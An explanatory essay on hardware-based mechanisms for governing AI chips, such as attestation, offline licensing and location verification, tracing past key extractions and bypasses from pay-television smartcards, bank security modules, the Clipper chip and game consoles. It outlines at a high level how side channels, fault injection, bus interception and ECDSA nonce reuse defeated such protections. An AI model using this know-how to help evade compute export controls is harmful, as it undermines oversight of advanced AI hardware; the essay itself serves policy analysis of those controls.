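# What past hardware key extractions predict about on-chip mechanisms for governing AI compute

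## What on-chip mechanisms ask a chip to keep secret

An on-chip mechanism is a feature of an AI chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. Much of the interest in these mechanisms comes from export controls. The United States limits who may buy its most advanced AI chips, but smugglers move some of them anyway, and paperwork can do little once a chip has crossed a border. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed that the chips help enforce the controls. A chip could supply proof of what it is running, or stop working without a current licence. Relatively few chips would be involved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of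 2023, and a handful of companies design and manufacture them.

An on-chip mechanism usually has to keep a secret from the chip's owner, whereas security hardware in a bank mostly protects the owner's secrets from other people. The owner is the party under scrutiny, and it can keep the chip in its own building for years, take it apart and hire help. Makers of pay-television cards, game consoles, phones and server processors have tried to keep secrets from owners in much the same situation since the 1990s, so there is a public record of how long such secrets last.

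### Signatures and keys

Most of these secrets are signing keys. A digital signature scheme uses a private key to produce signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. In a toy example of RSA, an old and still common scheme, the public key is (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check the signature, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, which is 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real systems replace 33 with a number of six hundred digits or more, which is impractical to factor.

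But the private key is still only a number, so anyone who copies it can produce equally valid signatures, and those signatures don't show which machine computed them.

A maker can give each chip its own key (a device key) or put the same key in every chip of a product line (a shared key). Shared keys are simpler to manage, but extracting the key from one chip compromises the whole product line. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, illustrates the difference with smartcards, which are plastic cards containing a small security chip. Pay-television cards often held a universal key, so a pirate who broke one card could make counterfeits in quantity, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that card's account.

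The choice between shared and device keys also affects what the maker can do after someone extracts a key. The maker can revoke the key, which means declaring it no longer trusted so that verifiers reject it. Revoking a device key shuts out one chip and any copies of its key, while revoking a shared key also shuts out every honest customer. Device keys still leave a single point of failure, because the maker has to vouch for each of them, normally with its own signing key. Someone who stole that signing key could vouch for chips that never existed.

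Signatures also protect the chip's own software, through a procedure called secure boot. When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that the factory wrote permanently into its memory. That program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of software before starting it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. Every later check depends on the first program, called the root of trust. Nothing checks that program, and a mistake in it generally lasts for the life of the chip.

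### One attestation from start to finish

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which a distant party can check. The secret key behind it is the attestation key. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. At the factory, the chip generates a key pair, keeps the private key and exports the public one. The maker signs a certificate, a short statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip with this serial number.
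2. Some time later a verifier, perhaps a regulator's server, picks a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip combines the random number with a digital fingerprint of its current firmware, signs the result with its private key, and returns it with the certificate.
4. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature. It also confirms that the random number is the one it sent, that the fingerprint matches approved firmware, and that nobody has revoked the key.

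The random number stops an owner from recording a good answer and replaying it later. If all the checks succeed, the verifier knows that something with the private key replied just now. To conclude that the reply came from that particular chip, running that particular firmware, the verifier must assume that the key never left the chip and that the chip signs only true statements.

### What the proposed uses depend on

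Three uses dominate the proposals, and they don't all need the same thing from the chip.

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The method depends on a private device key that the chip's owner cannot read, because a second machine with a copy of the key could sign replies from somewhere else.

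Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly receives a signed permission. The secret is the licensor's private key, which never enters the chip. The chip holds only the matching public key, in memory the owner must not be able to change.

In proof of computation, a chip measures its own work, such as the number of operations in a training run, and signs the measurements so that an outsider can check a developer's report. This requires a private device key, meters the owner cannot adjust, and, in many designs, a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator.

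A chip has to keep some values secret, but others it only has to protect from change. The licensor's public key can be published, but the copy in the chip must be protected from replacement, because an owner who installed his own public key could sign his own licences. O'Gara and colleagues list several more values of this sort in a licensing scheme, including the chip's identity number and the number of the last licence it used. The chip keeps the last licence number to stop an owner from using the same licence twice. An attacker gains very little by reading these values but can defeat the scheme by changing them. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that holders of some early payphone cards, without learning any secret, found a way to stop the chip from writing to its memory, so the count of remaining units never went down.

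A bypass defeats a protection without learning the secret behind it, while extraction copies the secret out of the device. An extracted key works in any machine that can run the same protocol, and the original chip may keep working normally. A physical bypass usually affects only the device the attacker worked on and takes new effort to repeat on another, though a bypass that needs only software can spread by download.

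With licensing, the chip holds no secret for its owner to extract. The licensor keeps the private key in a building the chip's owner doesn't control. But that key can unlock every chip that carries the matching public key, so a leak would be about as dangerous as the leak of a shared key.

### How secrets get out

*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) sorts attacks by how close the attacker comes to the silicon. Remote attacks use only the device's ordinary inputs and outputs. Local non-invasive attacks require the device to be at hand but leave it intact. Semi-invasive attacks require access to the chip's surface but no electrical contact with its internals, while invasive attacks involve that contact.

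Most software flaws belong to the remote class, and spending on physical protection does nothing against them. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a hardware security module, a hardened computer that banks and other companies use to guard their keys. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the flaw let them load their own firmware and download every secret in the module.

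A side channel is information that leaks through power use, timing, radiation or memory traffic. The current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it is handling, and statistical analysis of enough measurements can recover a key from those variations. Smartcard makers had known since the 1980s that this was possible in theory. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced a method that made it easy, and all the smartcards on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. Developing countermeasures delayed the industry for a couple of years. The cards already had this weakness when they were sold, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone certifying a chip today.

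Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can use. The error can make the chip skip a check, which gives the attacker a bypass. It can also allow extraction, since a single faulty RSA signature can be enough to reveal the private key. Careful programmers therefore have the chip check the result of a critical computation before releasing it.

Attackers can also open the chip and read signals or stored data directly from its circuits. Chipmakers defend against this with features such as a fine mesh of sensor wires over the surface, which triggers a circuit that erases the keys if the wires are cut or shorted. Shrinking circuits made these attacks harder for years, but the attackers' equipment also improved. *Tamper Resistance* estimates that laboratory machines that can cut and rebuild a chip's wiring rent for about a hundred dollars an hour.

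An owner can sometimes read a chip's data without opening anything, because a processor often keeps data in separate memory chips, connected by wiring the owner can reach. Encrypting that traffic helps but doesn't always protect the data. Markus Kuhn read out the entire memory of a mid-1990s processor that encrypted everything it stored outside itself, by altering the data and watching how the processor reacted.

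The last route avoids the device. Someone has to load keys into chips, or at least certify them, and an attacker can target that process instead. Edward Snowden reported that the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ had penetrated the key-loading process at the card maker Gemalto and obtained copies of the keys in millions of phone SIM cards. Carelessness can also expose the process. Anderson and colleagues describe a pay-television operator that used an ordinary PC to load its cards and later sold the machine second-hand; the buyer recovered the deleted software from the disk.

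A chip that generates its own key, as in the attestation above, avoids this exposure, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend this design. The chip needs a good internal source of randomness, however. Anderson's group once tested a card that produced the same key every time it received the command to generate a new one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI chips. Most research on physical attacks deals with smartcards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and may combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues think this complexity makes it harder for an attacker to find the right spot and harder for a defender to notice a hidden alteration. The heat makes defense harder, because a sealed protective enclosure also has to let it out. According to CNAS, commercial versions of the necessary features are not typically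 designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.

### Measuring how hard an attack is

Calling a chip secure means little without specifying the attacker. In 1991, IBM proposed three classes of attacker in a paper accompanying one of its security modules. Class 1 attackers are clever outsiders with moderately sophisticated equipment and limited knowledge of the system. Class 2 attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and often very good instruments. Class 3 attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and buy the most advanced tools. Engineers still use these terms, but *Tamper Resistance* calls the scheme a bit dated because class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment and class 3 now includes university groups.

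IBM's classes also don't account for whether the attacker minds being caught, which matters for governance. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care about being discovered.

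A tamper-resistant device makes its secrets hard to read or change, even for someone holding it. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but the attempt leaves traces an inspector can find. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally and the owner fears being caught, but it does little against an owner who no longer cares or won't let inspectors in.

Buyers mostly rely on certificates. The US government's standard for cryptographic hardware is FIPS 140, which dates from 1994 and has four levels. Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography*, a testing company's guide, summarises them:

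- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade components.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence.
- Level 3 requires tamper-resistant hardware and stronger authentication.
- Level 4 demands the most robust physical security.

*Tamper Resistance* describes a huge gap between the top two levels and says a Swiss army knife can sometimes defeat level 3. The current version of the standard is FIPS 140-3. Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a security vendor's explainer, says certificates under the previous version moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

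Smartcard makers more often use the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which evaluators score attacks numerically. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains the scoring. Evaluators score an attack once for finding it and demonstrating that it works, and again for repeating it on another device with the first attacker's instructions. Each time, they give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment the attacker needs. A further factor, for special test samples, often scores zero.

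In a hypothetical building-access system, each card has its own device key. A laboratory extracts one card's key through a side channel. This takes one expert three weeks, using public information, a few cards and equipment worth €50,000. With written instructions, a competent technician can then extract another card's key in an afternoon.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
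|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month | 3 | under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | expert | 5 | proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | public | 0 | public | 0 |
| Access | fewer than 10 samples | 0 | fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 11 | | 9 |

The sum is 20. ENISA gives no rating up to 15 points, then Basic from 16 to 20, Enhanced-Basic from 21 to 24, Moderate from 25 to 30, and High from 31. The hypothetical card therefore resists only attackers of Basic potential. Countermeasures that made both phases take more than a month would add seven points and raise the total to 27, which is Moderate. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure-chip standards, was still using this method in May 2026.

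Now suppose the same card held a shared key. After the first extraction, attackers don't need to repeat the work, because the instructions can include the key. ENISA's general rule in that case is to award no points for the second phase. The total drops to 11 and the card gets no rating, even though the silicon and the attack are the same.

ENISA regards a week-long extraction as impractical if the card holds only its own keys and the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss. An attack on a card that holds system-wide keys may succeed even if it takes a year. The owner of an AI chip would have no reason to report a loss, so key cancellation could not depend on such reports.

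The points also have weaknesses. Equipment scores depend mainly on purchase price, with "specialised" covering €10,000 to €200,000 and "bespoke" anything above that, although evaluators may reconsider the "bespoke" label if an attacker could rent the machine. ENISA also suggests only about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after which the evaluators estimate how long a full attack would take.

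A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. *Tamper Resistance* mentions a smartcard with a very high Common Criteria rating that applied only to its operating system, which ran on a chip with no real defence against physical probing. Vendors choose and pay the laboratory, and Anderson expects a sensible vendor to pick the least demanding one. Even an accurate rating becomes outdated as tools get cheaper and new kinds of attack appear. ENISA plans to revise its tables as that happens, but chips already in customers' hands keep the hardware defences they shipped with.

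## 1990 to 2008: pay-television cards, bank security modules and the Clipper chip

Smartcards came into wide use in the late 1980s, in mobile phones and satellite-television receivers, and for several years nobody had much evidence about how secure they were. In 1986 Anderson, then a banker, asked a salesman what protected the cards. The salesman replied that the machinery for making them cost $20 million. According to *Tamper Resistance*, customers wouldn't pay for serious security until about 1995. Makers relied on the tiny size of the circuits, the secrecy of the designs and the difficulty of getting chip-testing equipment. Phone cards didn't test these protections, because a subscriber who hacked his own SIM card could only charge calls to his own account.

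### A market for forged cards

Satellite television gave people a reason to break pay-television cards. A satellite's signal covered most of Europe, but a broadcaster usually had the rights to a film in only one or two countries and couldn't sell its cards elsewhere, which created a black market. Viewers across Europe had watched *Star Trek* on British satellite channels for years, but in 1993 it became available only in encrypted form. Germans could not buy it legally at any price, and many computing and engineering students began looking for weaknesses in the cards. Pirates could sell forged cards openly in Ireland and Canada because neither country had a law against it. Canada passed one only in 2002.

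The first attacks on pay-television cards worked without opening the chip. Some early systems gave every new customer a card that opened all the channels, then sent a message over the air to cancel the channels the customer hadn't paid for. Pirates blocked the message. After broadcasters closed gaps like this, pirates opened the chips and read the keys inside.

Broadcasters responded by storing several keys in each card and using only one at a time. A pirate watching a card at work saw only the current key, and when forgeries appeared, the broadcaster switched its genuine cards to an unused key. That defence failed when Oliver Kömmerling, a German chip analyst, found a way to read out a card's whole memory, including the unused keys. Broadcasters then issued cards with a separate encryption chip, meant to force pirates to copy hardware as well as software. In the first version, the encryption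 chip always worked out the key for the current programme and passed it to the card's processor, which only then checked whether the viewer was entitled to it, so pirates tapped the connection between the two to get the key.

Pay-television cards from this period did not stay secure for long. The British broadcaster BSkyB replaced a compromised card in 1994, and pirates had broken the replacement by 1995. Kömmerling and Markus Kuhn wrote in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) that since about 1994 attackers had reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor used in European pay television, and later in American and Asian systems. By then some pirates were hiring commercial laboratories, many of them in Canada, whose normal business was checking chips for patent infringement.

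Other criminals soon copied the idea. In early 1995, fraudsters reportedly made about $30 million by cloning a card that gave Portuguese farmers a fuel rebate.

### DirecTV's four cards

The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV launched in 1994 with a smartcard in every receiver. By March 1996 someone had reverse-engineered the first card, according to a report in Hack Watch News that Mike Duvos (1996) quoted on a mailing list. According to another 1996 post in the same thread, professionals usually analysed a card and sold imitations of it, then hobbyists sometimes extracted the code from the imitations and passed it around.

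DirecTV shipped its second card, the H card, from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reported that pirates had been using altered H cards for four years by January 2001, which implies that the card was broken within a few months of its release. Much of the hacking research took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate. The Department of Justice put the black-market price of an altered card at about $325 to $425. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, US customs agents sold 3,577 altered cards, mostly to dealers, for more than $516,000. The following month, DirecTV disabled all the cards sold through the agents' website.

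DirecTV could reprogram its cards over the air, and it first broadcast a program that looked for altered software and damaged it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then began sending a few bytes of new data at a time and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them, so the pirates had to install each update themselves. By November 2000, after 63 updates, the pirates had realised that the pieces formed a program. DirecTV triggered it on Sunday 21 January 2001. The program permanently disabled the card by writing an endless loop into a part of its memory that can be written only once.

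Estimates of how many cards the signal disabled vary widely. The Register wrote of thousands and the Los Angeles Business Journal of hundreds of thousands, while Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats a figure of 100,000. DirecTV's own spokesman called the tactic "a short-term solution", and piracy did recover. The signal had no effect on pirates who used a PC to imitate a card, and altered versions of the third card, the HU, were already on sale. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites selling workarounds for the disabled cards.

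In spring 2002 DirecTV began mailing its fourth card design in eight years. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported that the company planned to distribute more than 15 million cards over six months. Each card cost less than $10, but with postage, printing and customer support the whole swap cost "several tens of millions of dollars".

DirecTV had two advantages that a regulator of AI chips might lack. Its satellite signal reached the pirates' receivers, and the secret was stored on a cheap card that customers could replace themselves. The owner of a smuggled AI chip can keep it off the internet, and replacing a key built into the chip's hardware means replacing the chip.

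### What an attack cost

Anderson and Kuhn reported what these attacks cost in their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*. They used $30 of supplies from a pharmacy to expose the working chip inside a smartcard. Their main target was the Dallas DS5002FP, a processor with encrypted external memory that was used in payment terminals and pay-television systems. A European signals-security agency had described it as the most secure processor on general sale. Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory in less than three months, using an ordinary PC and about $300 of extra equipment. His attack exploited no weakness in the chip's physical defences or its ciphers. He needed the device in hand, and each chip had its own key, but the attack still yielded all the secrets of some pay-television systems built on the chip.

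Better-equipped attackers could do more. Researchers in Cambridge had reconstructed the layout of the Intel 80386, a 1980s PC processor, in two weeks. Machines that could cut and rebuild a chip's wiring cost several million dollars in 1996, but pirates rented time on them. By 1999, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, a modern machine cost less than half a million dollars and more than a hundred organisations owned one. A workstation for tapping signals on an exposed chip cost tens of thousands of dollars new, but a patient buyer could put together a second-hand one for under $10,000.

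Much of the expertise came from pay-television pirates. In *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, Anderson and Kuhn (1997) showed that a form of fault injection these hackers had known about for at least a year could also extract keys from standard ciphers. They also examined a bank security module from the late 1980s. Opening the case cut the power to its memory, which was supposed to erase the master keys. When they switched the module back on, 90 to 95% of the bits were still correct.

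The first break usually took much more time and equipment than the ones that followed. Kömmerling and Kuhn explain that opening a chip takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the packaging. But attackers often use what they learn from an opened card to develop a second attack that leaves cards intact, which they can usually repeat within seconds on any card of the same type and software version. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this many times in the pay-television market.

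A senior official at a military agency read a draft of the 1996 paper and agreed with its pessimism. He thought designers couldn't keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and could only make extraction slower and more expensive. Anderson and Kuhn knew of just two packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access, and both came from arms control. One, a missile sensor for the SALT II treaty, was never deployed. The other was a seismic sensor for verifying a nuclear test ban. Engineers lowered it into a drill hole in a steel tube and filled the hole with concrete, so the sensor itself would probably detect anyone trying to dig it out. Inspectors also made random visits.

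### How makers responded

The first countermeasures were often badly made. One family of smartcard chips had a circuit to detect an abnormally slow clock, a sign that someone might be stepping through the card's program. Ordinary card readers set it off so often that few programmers used it. In 1995 the chipmaker STM introduced the sensor mesh. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that a break in the meshes they examined only set a warning flag, and the design relied on the card's software to erase the keys. But a common way of reading out the memory began by disabling that software. On one chip, the data lines extended past the edge of the mesh.

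A more basic problem was that a smartcard has no battery, so it can't respond to tampering while it is out of a reader. An attacker could therefore disable the erasing circuit before switching the card on.

The chips did improve, and by 2005 high-end cards had sensors for light, voltage and clock speed, encrypted internal wiring, and layouts so jumbled that an attacker could no longer find the important parts by eye. Anderson and colleagues judged that, in general, only well-equipped laboratories with highly qualified engineers could break recent cards. They also reported that this progress was fragile. In 2002 Anderson and Sergei Skorobogatov showed that they could change individual bits in a chip's memory with light from a $30 second-hand camera flash, which exposed problems in some existing designs. One experimental defence protected against both such faults and attacks that measure power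 use, but it needed about three times as many logic gates.

### The IBM 4758

A bank's security module is large enough to hold a battery and a protective shell, so it can monitor the shell constantly and erase its keys as soon as someone breaks in. IBM's 4758, a module on a card that plugged into a server, was on the market by 1999 and was the first commercial product to reach FIPS 140 level 4. IBM wrapped the electronics in a sheet containing four overlapping zig-zag conductors, then embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material so that an attacker cutting into it would have trouble finding the conductors. Metal shielding and a filtered power supply guarded against side-channel attacks. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the module between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware.

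The Cambridge researchers got the keys out through the module's commands instead. A security module uses its keys on behalf of a host computer, which sends it commands from a fixed set. Most owners of the 4758 ran IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture. In 2001 Mike Bond, one of the researchers, published attacks in which a programmer with access to the host could extract keys by sending a series of commands that were each permitted.

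One of the flaws involved triple DES, a cipher that the module used with keys made of two halves. The software didn't bind the halves together properly, so an attacker could find a key with 2⁵⁷ guesses instead of 2¹¹². Bond and Richard Clayton did the search in a matter of days on a $995 off-the-shelf circuit board.

Jolyon Clulow, another member of the group, then examined the commands that bank modules use to check customers' PINs. He found that each reply to a slightly altered request leaked a little information about the PIN, and that enough replies revealed it.

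These attacks required no physical access, and the flaws were in the software rather than in any one module. Manufacturers issued patches, but researchers kept finding new flaws. IBM's level 4 certificate was accurate, but it covered only the hardware. *Tamper Resistance* adds that most competing modules were worse.

The flaws were hard to avoid because banks kept asking for new commands. One bank wanted to renumber its accounts without issuing new PINs, so it commissioned a command to adjust its records. The developers warned that the command was dangerous and should be removed after use. Nobody removed it, and a year or so later a programmer noticed that he could use it to find the difference between his own PIN and any other customer's. The designer of an earlier module, made for Visa, insisted that his product had been secure when he sold it and that later additions had introduced the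 flaws.

As of 2020, all the attacks on high-end modules that Anderson had seen exploited logical flaws. He described IBM's flagship at the time, the 4765, as not hugely changed from the 4758 apart from some bug fixes, and he reported no physical break of its shell either. This is the best result for tamper resistance in the period, but the modules are expensive and their sensitive alarms go off by accident. Anderson gives a price of $2,000 for a 4765, compared with $2 for a smartcard. Aircraft holds can get cold enough to make a module erase itself, and some modules that his group bought on eBay were dead on arrival. If AI chips had similar alarms, a false alarm could disable a far more expensive product.

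### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. It is the closest device from this period to an on-chip mechanism for governing AI, because it was meant to serve the government's purposes while in private hands. The chip encrypted communications with a classified cipher called Skipjack. It also sent a field with each message that the FBI could use to recover the message's key. The field included a checksum to stop users from sending a false field. This was a short number calculated with a secret key that every Clipper chip shared.

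Officials said the Clipper chip's physical protection could withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". After fabrication, the manufacturer set the secret cipher and each chip's own key in microscopic links, using a material chosen to be hard to examine under a microscope. But Anderson and Kuhn heard from a source they considered reliable that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the chip soon after its launch.

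A bypass discredited Clipper. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow function without opening a chip or learning any of its keys. The escrow field's checksum was only 16 bits long. With just 65,536 possible values, users could find by trial and error a field that passed the check but contained no information the government could use, and still get the full strength of the encryption.

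The weakness was in the design, so it affected every Clipper chip. A longer checksum would have helped, since each extra bit would have doubled the number of tries needed. The government replaced Clipper with another chip, Capstone, and eventually made Skipjack public.

### What designers had learned by 2008

In the 2001 edition of his textbook, Anderson wrote that he knew of no technology that could protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. In the 2007 edition, he thought this was still almost true, but that an attacker might now face a year's delay, spend more than a million dollars and still fail. He attributed the improvement to the efforts of pay-television companies and banks.

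That was a large change from the conditions Kuhn had described in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*. He expected pirates to reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a million dollars of profit in it. Obscure programming delayed them for only a few days. He concluded that operators should plan for key updates and replacement hardware while designing a system, and that smartcards of the time were unsuitable for holding secrets shared across a whole system. The 1996 paper similarly advised that a system should survive the loss of a moderate number of its devices, and that its makers should pay for hostile testing before customers' money depends on the system. Pay-television companies also learned to rely on the courts. According to TerraDaily, DirecTV won a $34 million judgment against an international piracy ring and another judgment of $19 million. Anderson credits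 legal action with much of the reduction in losses.

Designers had made less progress in deciding which commands a secure device should accept. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody knew a general way to make a device apply a secret to an adversary's inputs without leaking the secret. Researchers had only begun to use automated tools to search for dangerous sequences of commands.

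## 2001 to 2026: game consoles

Makers often sell game consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games. This works only if the console blocks copied games and any software the maker hasn't approved, so makers have built increasingly elaborate secure boot systems. Buyers keep the consoles at home, and many want to run copied games or homebrew, software that hobbyists write for themselves. Hobbyists also like to publish what they find, so the public record of launches and breaks is unusually good.

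### The original Xbox

Microsoft released the Xbox in November 2001. It was close to an ordinary PC, and its root of trust was a 512-byte program hidden in a support chip. The program contained a key for decrypting the next piece of software, and every console had the same key. Michael Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that the main processor would have been the ideal place for this program, but putting it there would have prevented Microsoft from using cheap off-the-shelf processors. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, which wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console.

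Because the program was in a separate chip, the key crossed the circuit board unencrypted every time the console started. A former employee later confirmed that Microsoft's developers had thought the connection was too fast for anyone to eavesdrop on. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built a circuit board that could intercept the data. Huang (2002) reports in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* that the work took three weeks of his spare time and that each board cost about $50, although he also used a programmable chip from his thesis project. Commercial equipment for the job cost at least $25,000.

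His May 2002 paper, dated six months after the launch, described a key extraction. The key was shared, so in the words of The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key*, "if you've got one, you've got them all."

Microsoft threw away thousands of finished chips and made new ones with a different key. The Xbox Linux Project had the new key two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. Microsoft had also added a check to detect altered software, but based it on a cipher that a well-known textbook warned against using for that purpose. Microsoft kept using the new chips because scrapping chips a second time would have cost too much.

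The Linux developers were uncomfortable putting Microsoft's secret key into code they gave away, so they looked for bypasses that didn't need it and found several. By 2003 an owner could run unapproved software by loading an altered saved game from a USB stick. Microsoft revoked the vulnerable programs one at a time until it reached one that existing games ran at startup. It did not revoke that program because doing so would have broken the games.

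Huang advised makers to assume that users would eventually learn any secret shipped in hardware. He suggested that the start-up program check the maker's signature instead of relying on a hidden key. The next generation of consoles relied more on signatures, and each console also had some keys of its own.

### Xbox 360 and Wii

The Xbox 360, released in November 2005, encrypted its memory. Tiny fuses in its processor blew during some updates, which stopped owners from going back to older software with known flaws. A small supervising program called a hypervisor allowed only signed code to run.

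The first public break of the Xbox 360 was a bypass that exploited a mistake in the hypervisor. According to *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007), Microsoft introduced the mistake in an update on 31 October 2006. The hacker had unapproved code running by 16 November and demonstrated it in public on 30 December. Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a patch six days later. The October update had weakened a console that went unbroken in its first year, much as new commands had weakened the bank security modules.

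Pirates could alter the disc drive, so they didn't need to defeat the hypervisor. The hacking group fail0verflow mentioned this in its talk *Console Hacking 2010* (transcript, Chaos Communication Congress, 2010). A later hack used a test port on the circuit board, but it also relied on a bug that Microsoft could fix.

In August 2011, five years and nine months after launch, a hacker called GliGli published a fault-injection attack that needed no such bug. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) reported that it worked on every model of the 360. It succeeded in about a quarter of attempts, so starting the console could take a few minutes. According to l33tdawg's *Xbox 360 claimed to be permanently hacked* (2011), software updates supposedly could not stop it. The attack was a bypass, and each owner had to install an extra chip.

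Nintendo's Wii went on sale in November 2006. Thirteen months later, at a conference in Berlin, a hacker known as bushing showed it running unapproved software. He and his colleagues had extracted keys by reading the console's memory while it was running (Williamson, *Wii 'tweezer' attacked*, 2007). The abstract of their next talk, *Console Hacking 2008* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2008), praised the Wii's design, which had withstood more than a year of concerted effort, and blamed the break on mistakes in its implementation.

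One of those mistakes was in how the Wii checked signatures. By the time Nintendo corrected it, about 30 million consoles had the faulty check in their start-up software, out of 73 million sold by late 2010. These figures come from the slides for *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), by a team that had by then renamed itself fail0verflow. Nintendo had released nine updates in three years, and the group thought only one contained a feature anybody wanted. A million people were using the group's program for installing homebrew.

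### PlayStation 3

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux but restricted its access to the graphics hardware. Nobody publicly broke the console's security for more than three years. Sony later released a slimmer model without OtherOS.

In early 2010, a little over three years after the PlayStation 3's launch, George Hotz used fault injection to bypass the older model's hypervisor. This was the console's first hardware-level break. fail0verflow considered it mostly academic because it was unreliable and needed awkward equipment, but Sony still removed OtherOS from consoles it had already sold. Later that year, a USB device that let owners play copied games went on sale. It left the hypervisor and the security processor intact, but neither of them helped prevent copied games from running.

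On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow announced that it had calculated several of Sony's private signing keys. The keys had never been inside the console. The group could calculate them from Sony's signatures because Sony had made a mistake in using the ECDSA signature scheme.

Each ECDSA signature involves a secret random number, *m*, that the signer must not use twice. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer gets *r* from *m* by a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, then chooses *s* so that

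*m* × *s* = *e* + *k* × *r*

Here *e* is a digital fingerprint of the message and *k* is the private key. An outsider can know *e*, *r* and *s*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *m*, so *k* is safe. A second signature normally has its own *m*, so it adds an unknown as well as an equation, but Sony used the same *m* for every signature.

Suppose *k* is 7, *m* is 5 and *r* is 3. A message with fingerprint 4 gets *s* = 5, since 5 × 5 = 4 + 7 × 3. A message with fingerprint 14 gets *s* = 7, since 5 × 7 = 14 + 7 × 3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *m* × 2 = 10, so *m* is 5. Putting that into the first equation gives 25 = 4 + 3*k*, so *k* is 7. Real signatures use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, but the same algebra works.

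Sony had encrypted its software, so the group first needed a way to read it. It found that the console's security processor would decrypt Sony's programs without checking which software had sent the request. The bank modules had a similar weakness.

Signatures made with the recovered keys were indistinguishable from Sony's own. The group still lacked some keys, including the one for signing games. Even so, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, Sony could hardly repair the damage, because a console that rejected the old signatures would also reject the games people already owned.

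Offline licensing of AI chips could fail the way the PlayStation 3's security did, because both depend on a private key that never enters the device. A licensor would in effect publish a long series of signatures and have to generate each one correctly.

### The wish to run Linux

Michael Steil, a guest in the same talk, showed a table of how long various devices had lasted. He argued that "Linux is inevitable" because either the maker supports it or hackers will break the device's security to run it.

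| Device | Year | Time to break | Hacked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | piracy |
| dbox2 (television receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
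| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed it | homebrew, piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
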